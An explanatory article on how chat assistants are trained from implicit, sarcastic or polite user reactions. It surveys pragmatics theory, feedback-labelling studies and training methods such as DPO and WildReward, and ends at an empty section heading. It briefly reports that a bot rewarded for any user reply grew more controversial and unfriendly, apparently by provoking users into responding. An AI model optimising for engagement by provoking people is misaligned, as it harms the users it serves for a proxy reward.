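# Learning from sarcastic, ironic and implicit user feedback in deployed AI systems

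## What is implicit feedback, and how often do users give it?

Implicit feedback is evidence of a user's opinion that comes from what they say or do next, rather than from a rating. A user may thank a chat assistant for a good answer, or respond to a poor one by complaining, rephrasing the question or leaving. Developers can store these responses and train the model further on them. Whether the model improves depends partly on how accurately the system interprets the responses, which can be hard because people are often sarcastic, polite or indirect.

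Suppose a user asks an assistant to move every date in a project plan back by a week, and the assistant returns the plan with the dates deleted. The user replies, "Brilliant, exactly what I needed." A system that learns from conversations could take the words literally, label the exchange "positive", and treat the plan without dates as an example of good work. If it labeled the exchange by what the user thinks, it would store "negative" and treat the plan as an example of what to avoid. The reply alone isn't enough to determine the right label, because a delighted user could have written it too.

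The user's message is a *reaction*, which is anything the user says or does after an answer, including copying the text or closing the window. The *verdict* is what the user actually thinks of the answer. A *reader*, which may be a language model or a simple rule, turns the reaction into a label or score for training, and so sets its *polarity*, which is whether it counts as positive or negative. The verdict on the dateless plan is negative, so a reader that labels the message as praise makes a *false accept*. Mistaking sincere praise for a complaint would be a *false reject*. A reader can also abstain, and then the model learns nothing from that reaction. For example, the reader in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), built for a small shopping assistant, gives no label to silence or a bare "hmm". *Explicit feedback*, by contrast, is a rating the user gives on request, such as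 a thumbs-up, a star score or a choice between two answers.

Usually only the user knows whether an answer was satisfactory, and their reaction is sometimes weak evidence of it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used a set of ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. One of these users had asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, got a flowery slogan, and replied with the single word "SHORTER". The reply gives an instruction and only implies a complaint. The detectors that Saito and colleagues tried on the users' messages did only moderately better than chance.

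### How a label changes a model

A chat model writes an answer by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking from the likely ones. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. A reward is a score for a finished answer, and training on rewards adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring answers less so. A preference pair is two answers to the same request with the better one marked, and training on it raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Models are trained in these ways because the changes carry over to similar requests.

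This arithmetic doesn't account for whether the label was right. Kongsilp's assistant works through tasks by day and trains at night on the attempts that a judge has accepted. If the judge accepts a failure, training on it teaches the model to repeat it. A "positive" label on the dateless plan would make the assistant slightly more likely to delete dates next time. One such label among many thousands would hardly matter, but it becomes a problem when a reader makes the same mistake every time users express themselves in the same way.

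Many systems add an intermediate step. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used reactions to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is, here on a scale from 1 (the user rejects it) to 4 (the user is clearly satisfied). They then had a chat model write eight answers to each of many new requests, and paired the answer with the highest predicted score with the lowest-scoring one. In this set-up, a misread reaction can influence answers that no user has seen.

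### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' feedback on the previous answer into five kinds, of which one is positive and four count as negative.

- Praise: the user confirms that the model did well, perhaps thanking it ("Thank you!").
- Rephrasing: the user repeats the request or puts it another way, often as though the first attempt had never happened ("Actually, I wanted...").
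- Pointing out an error and correcting it: the user explains what went wrong or how to fix it ("No, I wanted you to...").
- Pointing out an error without correcting it: the user gives the model nothing more to go on ("That's incorrect").
- Asking for clarification: the user wants something that the answer should have contained, or wants it confirmed ("Are you sure?").

The last kind is the hardest to classify. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place it somewhere between praise and complaint, since the user seems to think the answer was heading in the right direction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use the same five kinds in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and give the example of a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. They treat this as a sign that the first plot fell short. It probably did, but a user who was happy with the plot could send the same message as the next step in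 the work. One message can also contain two kinds of feedback. Liu and colleagues found a user who called an answer good and asked the model to continue from step 17 in the same message.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call these cues "explicit" because they are visible in the text, while Liu and colleagues call them "implicit". "Implicit" fits the definitions above, since nobody asked the user for a rating. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also dropped a category from earlier work, in which the user ignores an error and carries on, because such a message contains no feedback to extract.

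Don-Yehiya and colleagues observe that a reader can usually recognise praise from its vocabulary alone ("ty", "great!"), but needs the rest of the conversation to make sense of a rephrased request. This holds for sincere praise, but sarcasm can use the same words. Sarcasm is irony aimed at someone or something, and it most often takes the form of praise worded to convey criticism. Some published methods don't account for this. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats thanks in the next message as a sign of satisfaction with the previous answer. The labelling instructions that Peng and colleagues wrote list "Perfect answer." as an example of a positive reaction. Those instructions give the classifier the assistant's answer, so a capable model could notice a flaw such as missing dates, but they also tell it to judge "based solely on the user's latest message".

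### How often users react

Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort the messages. It classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers read 200 of the messages themselves and found that 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

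That 1% may be somewhat low. The classifier's instructions were to call a message positive only on strong evidence. The researchers had also filtered out queries of fewer than five words. If that filter covered follow-ups as well as opening requests, it removed every plain "Thank you!" but would have kept five-word praise such as "Brilliant, exactly what I needed".

Hand counts on another collection point the same way about praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues went through the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chats with 25 different models, and kept 223 after removing non-English and offensive ones. They found feedback in 77 of them, 101 cases in all:

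| Kind of reaction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | 24 |
| Error pointed out, with correction | 18 |
| Error pointed out, without correction | 13 |
| Praise | 9 |

An automatic search of the whole collection then found about 15 negative cases for each positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't find this surprising, because correcting a model helps users get what they want and thanking it doesn't.

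Feedback also tends to occur in longer conversations. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), the first version of the same paper, reports that the average LMSYS conversation had 2 turns and the average conversation with feedback had 5.5. Liu and colleagues looked at this more closely by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. (They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a faulty annotation.) The table gives the number of messages with feedback out of the number they labelled.

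| Position of the user's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Praise was rare at every stage. The totals differ widely from those of Peng and colleagues. On the same WildChat collection, one team found an opinion in 18% of follow-ups and the other in 165 of 179 (92%).

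Most of this gap probably comes from what each team counted as feedback. Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request or a clarifying question as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues told their classifier to label a follow-up question neutral unless it carried a clear cue. The samples also differ. Nearly half of the WildChat messages in the table come from the fifth turn or later, and the sample is small, at 34 conversations. The LMSYS column is also biased, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. There is therefore no single rate of implicit feedback. Users seldom state an opinion plainly, but long conversations are full of messages from which one could infer an opinion.

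Workplace data look much like the stricter count. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns. An automatic sentiment classifier rated about 7% of the turns negative and 1% positive. Developers used the assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on 0.6% of turns.

ChatGPT is the exception, with positive follow-ups outnumbering negative ones by more than four to one in mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which summarises a study by OpenAI and university researchers. The ratio was seven to one in conversations about self-expression and about two to one in technical help. Consumers chatting about their lives may well be warmer than engineers fixing software. However, the human annotators who checked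 the positive and negative labels on 149 WildChat conversations agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. Their kappa was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratios are therefore weak evidence that praise is plentiful, but they are still a reason not to assume that it is scarce in every product.

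### Why developers want it anyway

Implicit feedback is useful because users give too few explicit ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users ever press a thumbs button, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Paid annotators can fill some of the gap, but they are slow and expensive, and they judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Search engines and recommender systems faced the same problem long ago and came to rely on implicit signals.

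Conversations cost almost nothing to collect, and there are a huge number of them. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025. If just one in a hundred of those 2.5 billion daily messages contained an opinion, that would be 25 million opinions a day, from people who knew what they had wanted.

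They also contain information that a model can't easily supply for itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise faulty answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) resolved the issue in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. An AI judge scored the revisions, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human annotator (kappa 0.24). But the gain also appeared in a test where the researchers had planted the errors, and there the judge agreed well with people (0.81). Some feedback applies only to the user who gave it, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The study's filter judged only 48% of the feedback relevant to all users.

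Praise, unlike complaints, identifies answers worth imitating, which the simplest kind of training needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback for their 2024 paper, but their first training runs used only positive examples, of which they had 8,448. Peng and colleagues enlarged their positive set by 29% by relabelling about 12,310 neutral messages as positive because a similar message nearby in the conversation had been positive.

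Praise is so scarce that misreading even a small share of complaints as praise can make much of the apparent praise false. If the WildChat proportions are accurate, 10,000 follow-ups contain 100 positive reactions and 1,700 negative ones. Suppose a reader recognises all the sincere praise but mistakes 3% of the negative reactions for praise, the ceiling Kongsilp set when tuning one of his readers. That would add 51 false positives to the 100 real ones, so about a third of the answers the model learns to imitate would be failures. At a 6% error rate, about half would be. The opposite error does little damage, since misreading 3% of the praise would add only three wrong labels to well over a thousand complaints.

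This calculation may understate the number of false positives because it treats the 1% as sincere. A classifier produced that figure from the users' words, so it already includes any sarcasm the classifier missed. The result also depends heavily on the ratio of positive to negative reactions. At four to one, as in the ChatGPT study, the same 3% error would leave fewer than one false positive in every hundred.

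## Why do users say one thing and mean another?

Anyone who saw the project plan with its dates deleted would probably take "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" as a complaint. Philosophers and linguists disagree about how people recognize this, particularly about what a listener has to know. That question matters for automated readers too, because a system without the necessary knowledge can't tell whether the feedback is positive or negative, however well it handles language.

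### Irony as an obvious falsehood

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) started from the idea that people in conversation usually cooperate. They tend to follow rules, which he called maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs, stay relevant, be clear, and don't say what you believe to be false. Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim so blatantly that deception can't be the aim, which Grice called flouting. The listener assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for something else they could mean.

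In Grice's example of irony, X has betrayed one of A's secrets to a business rival, and A says to people who know this, "X is a fine friend." They can tell that A doesn't believe it, and A knows they can tell. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean something related to it, and the most obviously related claim is its opposite.

Grice listed what a listener relies on to work out what a speaker implies: the ordinary meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both people have all of this and know that they do. For the project plan, the context is the request and the returned file, and the background knowledge is that a plan without dates is useless. It is harder to ensure that both sides share this knowledge. An assistant that had noticed the missing dates would probably not have returned the plan, so a sarcastic user is often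 relying on a fact that the assistant has just missed. A reader that labels the conversation later can more easily work out what the user meant, provided it has the file and checks it.

Grice also distinguished flouting a maxim from quietly violating it, which is the difference between sarcasm and a polite lie. A sarcastic user expects the listener to notice the falsehood, while a user who says "That's lovely, thank you" about a useless plan, to be kind or to get away quickly, would rather nobody noticed. The wording of a sarcastic message may therefore contain clues that a skillful polite lie does not.

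Written sarcasm has fewer clues than spoken sarcasm, which tone of voice often gives away. For *Sarcasm SIGN*, Peled and Reichart (2017) collected 3,000 tweets that their writers had tagged #sarcasm, and paid ten people, half of them with a background in comedy writing, to restate the tweets sincerely. Five people worked on each tweet and could look up anything they didn't understand. Even so, some or all of the five saw no sarcasm in some tweets and left the text unchanged. "Way to go California!" contains no exaggeration, and makes sense as sarcasm only to someone who knows what California had done.

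People who recognised the sarcasm still differed over what it meant. One person restated the tweet "What a great way to end my night" as a horrible way to end a night, and another wrote that it wasn't the night they had been hoping for. Grice expected this kind of vagueness, since several unstated meanings may fit a remark equally well. The polarity of a sarcastic message is therefore easier to recover than its strength. A system that scores reactions from 1 to 4, like the one in *WILDREWARD*, would have little evidence for choosing between a 1 and a 2.

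### Irony as echo or pretence

Grice's account doesn't explain why anyone would use irony. If both people can see that the plan has no dates, a remark that means "this is not what I needed" tells neither of them anything new, and a user who wanted to convey it could just say so. In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, Sperber and Wilson (1981) proposed that an ironic speaker mentions the words, as if quoting them, rather than asserting them. The words echo something that somebody said, thought or hoped, and the speaker mentions them to express an attitude towards them, usually a mocking one.

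According to the echo theory of irony, the listener has to identify what the speaker is echoing. "Exactly what I needed" might echo the assistant's own sign-off ("Your updated plan is ready to go!") or the hope with which the user made the request. The theory predicts that people should recognise irony more easily when there is an earlier remark or thought for it to echo. Psychologists tested this in 1984 with short anecdotes that either included or omitted one, and the results favoured the theory. A reader that sees only the user's last message can't identify what earlier remark or thought it echoes.

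The theory may also explain why ironic praise is more common than ironic blame. People usually hope for success, so when something fails, a speaker can nearly always echo that hope. Ironic blame, such as saying "Useless as ever, I see" about a good answer, works only if somebody had expected a bad one.

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig offered a rival explanation in *On the Pretense Theory of Irony* (1984). The speaker pretends to be a foolish person speaking sincerely to an audience that would believe them, and expects the real audience to see through the pretence. One of their examples was Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends eating the children of the Irish poor. It is hard to say whom Swift was echoing, since nobody had seriously suggested this. To recognise the pretence, listeners need to know enough about the speaker to judge what they would say sincerely. A user who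 has sent four messages about deadlines is unlikely to mean it when they praise a plan without any. A system that takes the praise literally makes the same mistake as the imaginary audience.

Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some researchers consider the echo and pretence theories impossible to tell apart, and that others have combined them. Developers don't need to settle this dispute, because a system that interprets feedback can combine the different kinds of evidence the theories suggest: whether the answer worked, what the assistant and the user said earlier, and what this user cares about. A system that judges by the latest message alone, as in *WILDREWARD*, would ignore most of this evidence.

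### Politeness and indirect complaints

Irony is one of several ways to avoid complaining plainly. In *Politeness*, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987) explained indirectness in terms of "face", a person's wish for approval and for freedom from interference. A complaint threatens the face of whoever receives it. Speakers estimate the threat by adding up the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and how serious the act is in their culture. They speak less directly as the total rises. When it is high, they go "off record", choosing words that would let them deny having complained, and when it is higher still, they say nothing. Off-record strategies include hints, understatement, irony and rhetorical questions.

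This formula suggests that people should be blunt with a chatbot, which has no power over them. Some are, like the user who replied to a flowery slogan with "SHORTER". But people also seem to be polite to machines out of habit. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. People were kinder about the computer when they answered on that same machine than when they answered on paper or on a different computer. Those machines were far simpler than a modern assistant, which writes like a person and often apologises. People are probably at least as polite to something that seems more human, though the experiments didn't test that.

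Politeness of this sort would explain the *polite give-up*, in which a user who didn't get what they wanted thanks the assistant warmly for its effort and leaves. The gratitude may be sincere, but it doesn't indicate whether the answer was any good.

An *indirect complaint* conveys dissatisfaction without stating it, though some linguists use the term for grumbling to a friend about somebody else. Elite Olshtain and Liora Weinbach, who ranked complaints by severity in the 1980s, put remarks that avoid mentioning the offence at the mild end. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writing a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job says only that the student's English is excellent and attendance at tutorials has been regular. Every word may be true and favourable. The criticism lies in what the teacher left out, and readers will notice it only if they know what a good reference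 would contain. A user who replies to the dateless plan with "The formatting looks nice" criticises it in much the same way.

### Six reactions that are easy to misread

The table applies these ideas to the project plan. In the first five rows, the assistant has deleted the dates, and in the last, it has moved them correctly.

| Type | Example | Words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic praise | "Brilliant, exactly what I needed." | Positive | Negative |
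| Polite give-up | "Thanks so much for your help, I'll do it by hand." | Positive | Negative |
| Settling | "I guess that'll do." | Weakly positive | Mildly negative |
| Rhetorical question | "Did you even look at the dates?" | Neutral | Negative |
| Understatement | "It's a little light on dates." | Mildly negative | Strongly negative |
| Friendly insult | "You smug machine, you even caught the bank holiday." | Negative | Positive |

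A system that takes the words literally would make false accepts on the first three rows and a false reject on the last. It might well discard the rhetorical question as a neutral follow-up. Understatement is less dangerous when the words correctly show approval or disapproval, as they do here, because the system misjudges only its strength. Grice's example is "He was a little intoxicated", said of a man who had broken all the furniture. But understatement can also express approval. "Not bad at all" may be high praise from one user and a grudging pass from another.

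A user who settles accepts the answer but would have preferred a better one, so neither "positive" nor "negative" describes the verdict well. Assigning neither label may be the most accurate choice, unless the user repairs the plan in the next message.

The polite forms are hard for people too. In *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators sorted sarcastic lines from short dialogues into seven types. Agreement was 87% for self-deprecating sarcasm, 57% for polite sarcasm (insincere compliments) and 39% for "brooding" sarcasm, which hides frustration behind politeness, as in "Sure, I'd love to stay late again". These figures overstate the difficulty for a system reading feedback, which only needs to tell whether the speaker is pleased or unhappy. Two annotators who disagree about whether a line is polite or brooding can still agree that the speaker is unhappy.

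Gao and colleagues also describe a playful insult that every model they tested misread. One friend teases another with "Like you, you big liar!" Human annotators marked the line as not sarcastic, but the models, which were all from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, labelled it as the rude, provocative kind of sarcasm. The researchers blame the models' attention to surface features such as exaggeration. People who know each other well can insult each other safely because both know that no offence is meant, but a transcript may contain little evidence of that.

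### Weighing the words against the outcome

Justine Kao and Noah Goodman (2015), in *Let's Talk (Ironically) About the Weather*, turned reasoning of this kind into a probability model. A speaker describes the weather with a word somewhere between "terrible" and "amazing", and a listener who already has some idea of the weather works out what the speaker means. The listener imagines a speaker choosing words for somebody who takes everything literally. That speaker may have any of several goals: to report the weather, to show whether they feel good or bad about it, or to show how strongly they feel. For each combination of weather and feeling, the listener computes

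P(weather, feeling | words) ∝ P(weather) × P(feeling | weather) × Σ P(goal) × P(words | weather, feeling, goal)

The sum is over the speaker's possible goals, and "∝" means "is proportional to", so the listener scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a speaker says "amazing" during a blizzard. The word misdescribes the weather, but even a listener who took it literally would learn that the speaker feels strongly, so a speaker who wants to convey strong feeling might choose it. The real listener can see the blizzard, knows that good weather is very unlikely, and concludes that the feeling must be negative. When Kao and Goodman showed people pictures of the weather with remarks like these, their model's interpretations closely matched people's. Their earlier model of exaggeration could not explain irony until they separated the strength of a feeling from whether it was positive or negative.

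This fits Peled and Reichart's observation that most sarcasm uses strong sentiment words. The ironic reading also depends heavily on the blizzard. Under the same calculation, "amazing" would be sincere in ordinary weather.

A simpler calculation shows the effect on feedback. Suppose users say "great job" after 5% of failures and 30% of successes, and always mean it ironically after a failure. The table covers 1,000 answers to a hard kind of request, which the assistant fails 90% of the time, and 1,000 to an easier kind, which it fails 20% of the time.

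| | Hard requests | Easier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 200 |
| "Great job" after a failure | 45 | 10 |
| "Great job" after a success | 30 | 240 |
| Probability that "great job" is ironic | 45 ÷ 75 = 0.6 | 10 ÷ 250 = 0.04 |

The words and the users' habits are the same in both columns. Only the failure rate differs, and this changes the right reading from "probably ironic" to "almost certainly sincere".

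Users are six times as likely to say "great job" after a success as after a failure, so the praise divides the odds of failure by six. On hard requests, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, which gives the 0.6 in the table. Praise is more likely ironic than sincere only if the reader already puts the probability of failure above 6 in 7, or about 86%. A reader rarely has reason to think failure that likely without looking at the answer. If it opens the returned plan, finds no dates and raises the probability of failure to 0.99, the praise is ironic with probability 0.94.

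A system interpreting feedback therefore needs evidence about the outcome as well as the words. Even then it may misjudge the user's verdict, because the example assumes that all praise for a failure is ironic. Some praise would come from polite users whose verdict is still negative, and some from users who haven't opened the file yet and are sincerely pleased for now.

### How people talk to machines

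The 5% and 30% are invented, because there is no good estimate of how often people are sarcastic to chatbots or voice assistants, or how often they praise an answer that failed. Studies of how people talk to machines have mostly counted things that are easier to spot, such as swearing and thanks.

The best-known recent figure is from *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026), which reported in November 2026 that 33% of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, the company Searchable analysed 8 million messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026 to get this figure. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* gives the company's finding as covering the past year, and adds that 19.1 of every 10,000 words Americans addressed to the chatbots were derogatory.

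A single outburst in a year is enough to put someone in that third of users, and fewer than one word in 500 was derogatory, so the one-third figure makes hostility sound more common than it was. Neither number measures sarcasm. A count of swear words and slurs would miss a sarcastic "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" and could include a friendly insult from a satisfied user.

葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that failures to follow instructions, wrong or invented answers and misunderstood requests accounted for 52% of the hostile messages. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture from the chatbot. At least 60% of the hostile messages were therefore reactions to something the chatbot had done, so an insult is fairly good evidence that the user was unhappy with what it did.

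葉 also reports that chatbots resolved 24% of problems when the user was insulting and 35% when the user wasn't. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) concludes that rude users make things worse for themselves. The gap may also arise because people are more likely to swear at a chatbot when their problem is hard, and chatbots would resolve fewer hard problems anyway. If some of the users behind the 24% figure got what they wanted in the end, anyone interpreting an insult should apply it to the answer just before it, not to the whole conversation.

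Evidence about politeness is more limited. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by Tidio, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, in which most people said they stay polite to AI even when frustrated. Many reported being both rude and kind in the same conversation, and people who curse at chatbots said they still thank them. These answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and they don't show how many of the thanks followed a useful answer.

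Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in US panel, found a reaction to an answer in only 19% of political conversations. Sarcastic reactions can't be more common than that in this group, but this upper limit is too high to be very informative. The study also found that in 80% of disputes the user was asserting a view they already held, so a complaint about a political answer may reflect the user's politics more than the quality of the answer.

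To measure sarcasm and polite thanks properly, researchers would need users' own judgments of the answers. The ChatGPT conversations that Saito and colleagues studied include such judgments for dissatisfying answers, so researchers could in principle count how many of those answers users praised, then ask the users whether they meant it.

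## How does a conversation become a training signal?

In most published methods, developers find a user's reaction in their logs, interpret it, link that interpretation to an earlier answer, and train the model to give similar answers more or less often. The methods differ in how much of the user's message they keep. Early ones reduced it to a word count or a mood, later ones reduced it to a satisfaction score, and several recent ones use the whole message.

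Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a report, the assistant cuts a table of prices, and the user replies, "Brilliant, you deleted the one table I needed." This feedback is negative, and unlike in "Brilliant, exactly what I needed", the user also explains what went wrong. The newer methods can use that explanation.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat and find reactions. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In 26.5%, the user tried again and gave some feedback. In 4.8%, the user repeated the request without feedback, and 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, users tried again with feedback in 83% of messages.

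Nearly every method attaches a user's reaction to the answer just before it, but Liu and colleagues point out that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. Jin and colleagues introduced a different problem by replacing the answers. They didn't want to train Meta's Llama model on answers that GPT models had written, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant turns to fit around them. As a result, a complaint about a deleted table could follow an answer that still has its table.

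For the last step, many of these methods use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs. For each pair it computes

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the answer marked as better and y⁻ the one marked as worse. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference in brackets. Training lowers the loss by making the model favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than the frozen copy does.

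Before training starts, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whichever answer is marked "better". A swapped pair therefore has the same loss as a correct one, and it pushes the model just as hard, but in the wrong direction.

### Reply length, sentiment and other surface clues

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chit-chat bot that collected its own training examples. A classifier estimated the person's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the bot's last line and the person's reply. If the score was above 0.5, the bot stored the person's reply as an example of something good to say. If it was below 0.5, the bot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. Either kind of example improved the bot's choice of replies, and the two together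 improved it most.

The bot never imitated its own lines, which kept most of its mistakes out of the training data. If the classifier scored the reply about the table above 0.5, the bot would learn to say "Brilliant, you deleted the one table I needed" to other people, rather than learn to delete tables. It would also miss the chance to ask what it had done wrong.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used cruder clues to label 3.1 million replies from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. A reply counted as good if, for example, the user answered it at all, answered in at least 20 words, or answered joyfully. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. Then they had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies at a time and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

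Crowdworkers compared the results with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. The second column shows the result of applying each rule to the eight-word reply about the table.

| A reply is good if the user... | Label after the sarcastic reply | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
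|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot) | | | 17% | 9% |
| answers at all | Good | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| writes at least 5 words | Good | +5 | 19% | 9.5% |
| writes at least 20 words | Bad | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| is positive, in at least 5 words | Depends on "Brilliant" | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| is joyful, in at least 5 words | Depends on "Brilliant" | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Rewarding the bot for getting any reply made it more controversial and less friendly, and people didn't prefer it. Pang and colleagues suspect that provoking users gets them to write back. The 20-word rule did best with the crowdworkers but also made the bot less friendly. The rule labels the sarcastic reply correctly only because the reply was short, and it would count a furious paragraph about the table as praise.

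The sentiment and joy rules reduced both kinds of bad behaviour, probably because they don't reward anger. They are also the rules most vulnerable to sarcasm, since a classifier may read a sarcastic "Brilliant" as praise. Pang and colleagues changed only which candidate reply the bot sent, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on these signals would change a model's behaviour.

### Satisfaction scores

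A language model can take the whole message into account, so later methods use one to judge how satisfied the user seems. Peng and colleagues sorted WildChat reactions into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral reactions, corrected for some unfair complaints about refusals, and numbered the other four from 1 to 4. That left about 186,000 labelled answers.

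A simple way to train on these would be to predict the number directly, but that assumes the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The WildReward model instead answers three yes-or-no questions about each answer x: is its level y above 1, above 2, and above 3? The training loss is

L = −Σ [ 1(y > k) × log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) × log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

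where 1(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. The final score adds up the three probabilities:

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would score 2.5. The reply about the table points out an error, so the right label is probably 2, which makes the answers to the three questions yes, no and no. If the reader sees only praise, it assigns a 4 and all three answers become yes. Two of the three targets are then wrong, and the reward model learns to give high scores to reports with missing tables.

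Polarity can also flip without sarcasm. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive because it suggests the user is engaged, while Liu and colleagues treat a request for clarification as negative. A user who asks "Could you explain the second step?" might therefore raise an answer's score in one system and lower it in the other, even if both systems apply their own rules correctly.

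The 8-billion-parameter WildReward judged answers well on some tests and poorly on others. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a reward model has to ignore length and polish, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of those eight. Training Llama-3.1-8B with WildReward's scores raised Llama's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when it was trained with scores from ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. The average with WildReward reached only 58.6 when the training answers were prepared in advance instead of generated during training.

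WildReward also beat conventional reward models at predicting whether users had reacted well or badly in 948 exchanges held out from training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same kind of automatic pipeline labelled the test exchanges. If that pipeline labels sarcasm as praise, a reward model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

#### Using only the complaints

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *DRIFT* around user dissatisfaction, which is far more common than praise. They used each answer that a user disliked as the worse half of a preference pair. To get the better half, they showed the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and told it to write a better answer. They then updated the model with DPO and repeated the process, so that the better answers improved along with the model.

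On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48.7 to 51.7. Wang and colleagues also tried a rival method, SPIN, which pairs answers that satisfied users with the model's own answers and treats the model's as worse. After two rounds of SPIN, the model's score had fallen to 37.9. This could happen even without false praise, because the praised answers came from older ChatGPT models and Qwen2.5 could probably write better ones by itself.

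If the reader mistakes the sarcastic reply about the missing table for praise, DRIFT usually just loses an example, because it builds no pair from that answer. The exception is a warm-up stage, which uses 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user seemed satisfied after a revision. If the report with the missing table were itself a revision, misreading "Brilliant" as praise would put that report into the training data as the better answer.

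A false reject does more harm in DRIFT. If a delighted user writes "You smug machine, you even caught the bank holiday" and the reader takes it as an insult, a good answer becomes the rejected one in a preference pair, and the preferred one is a new answer that nobody has checked.

### Rewriting the answer from the complaint

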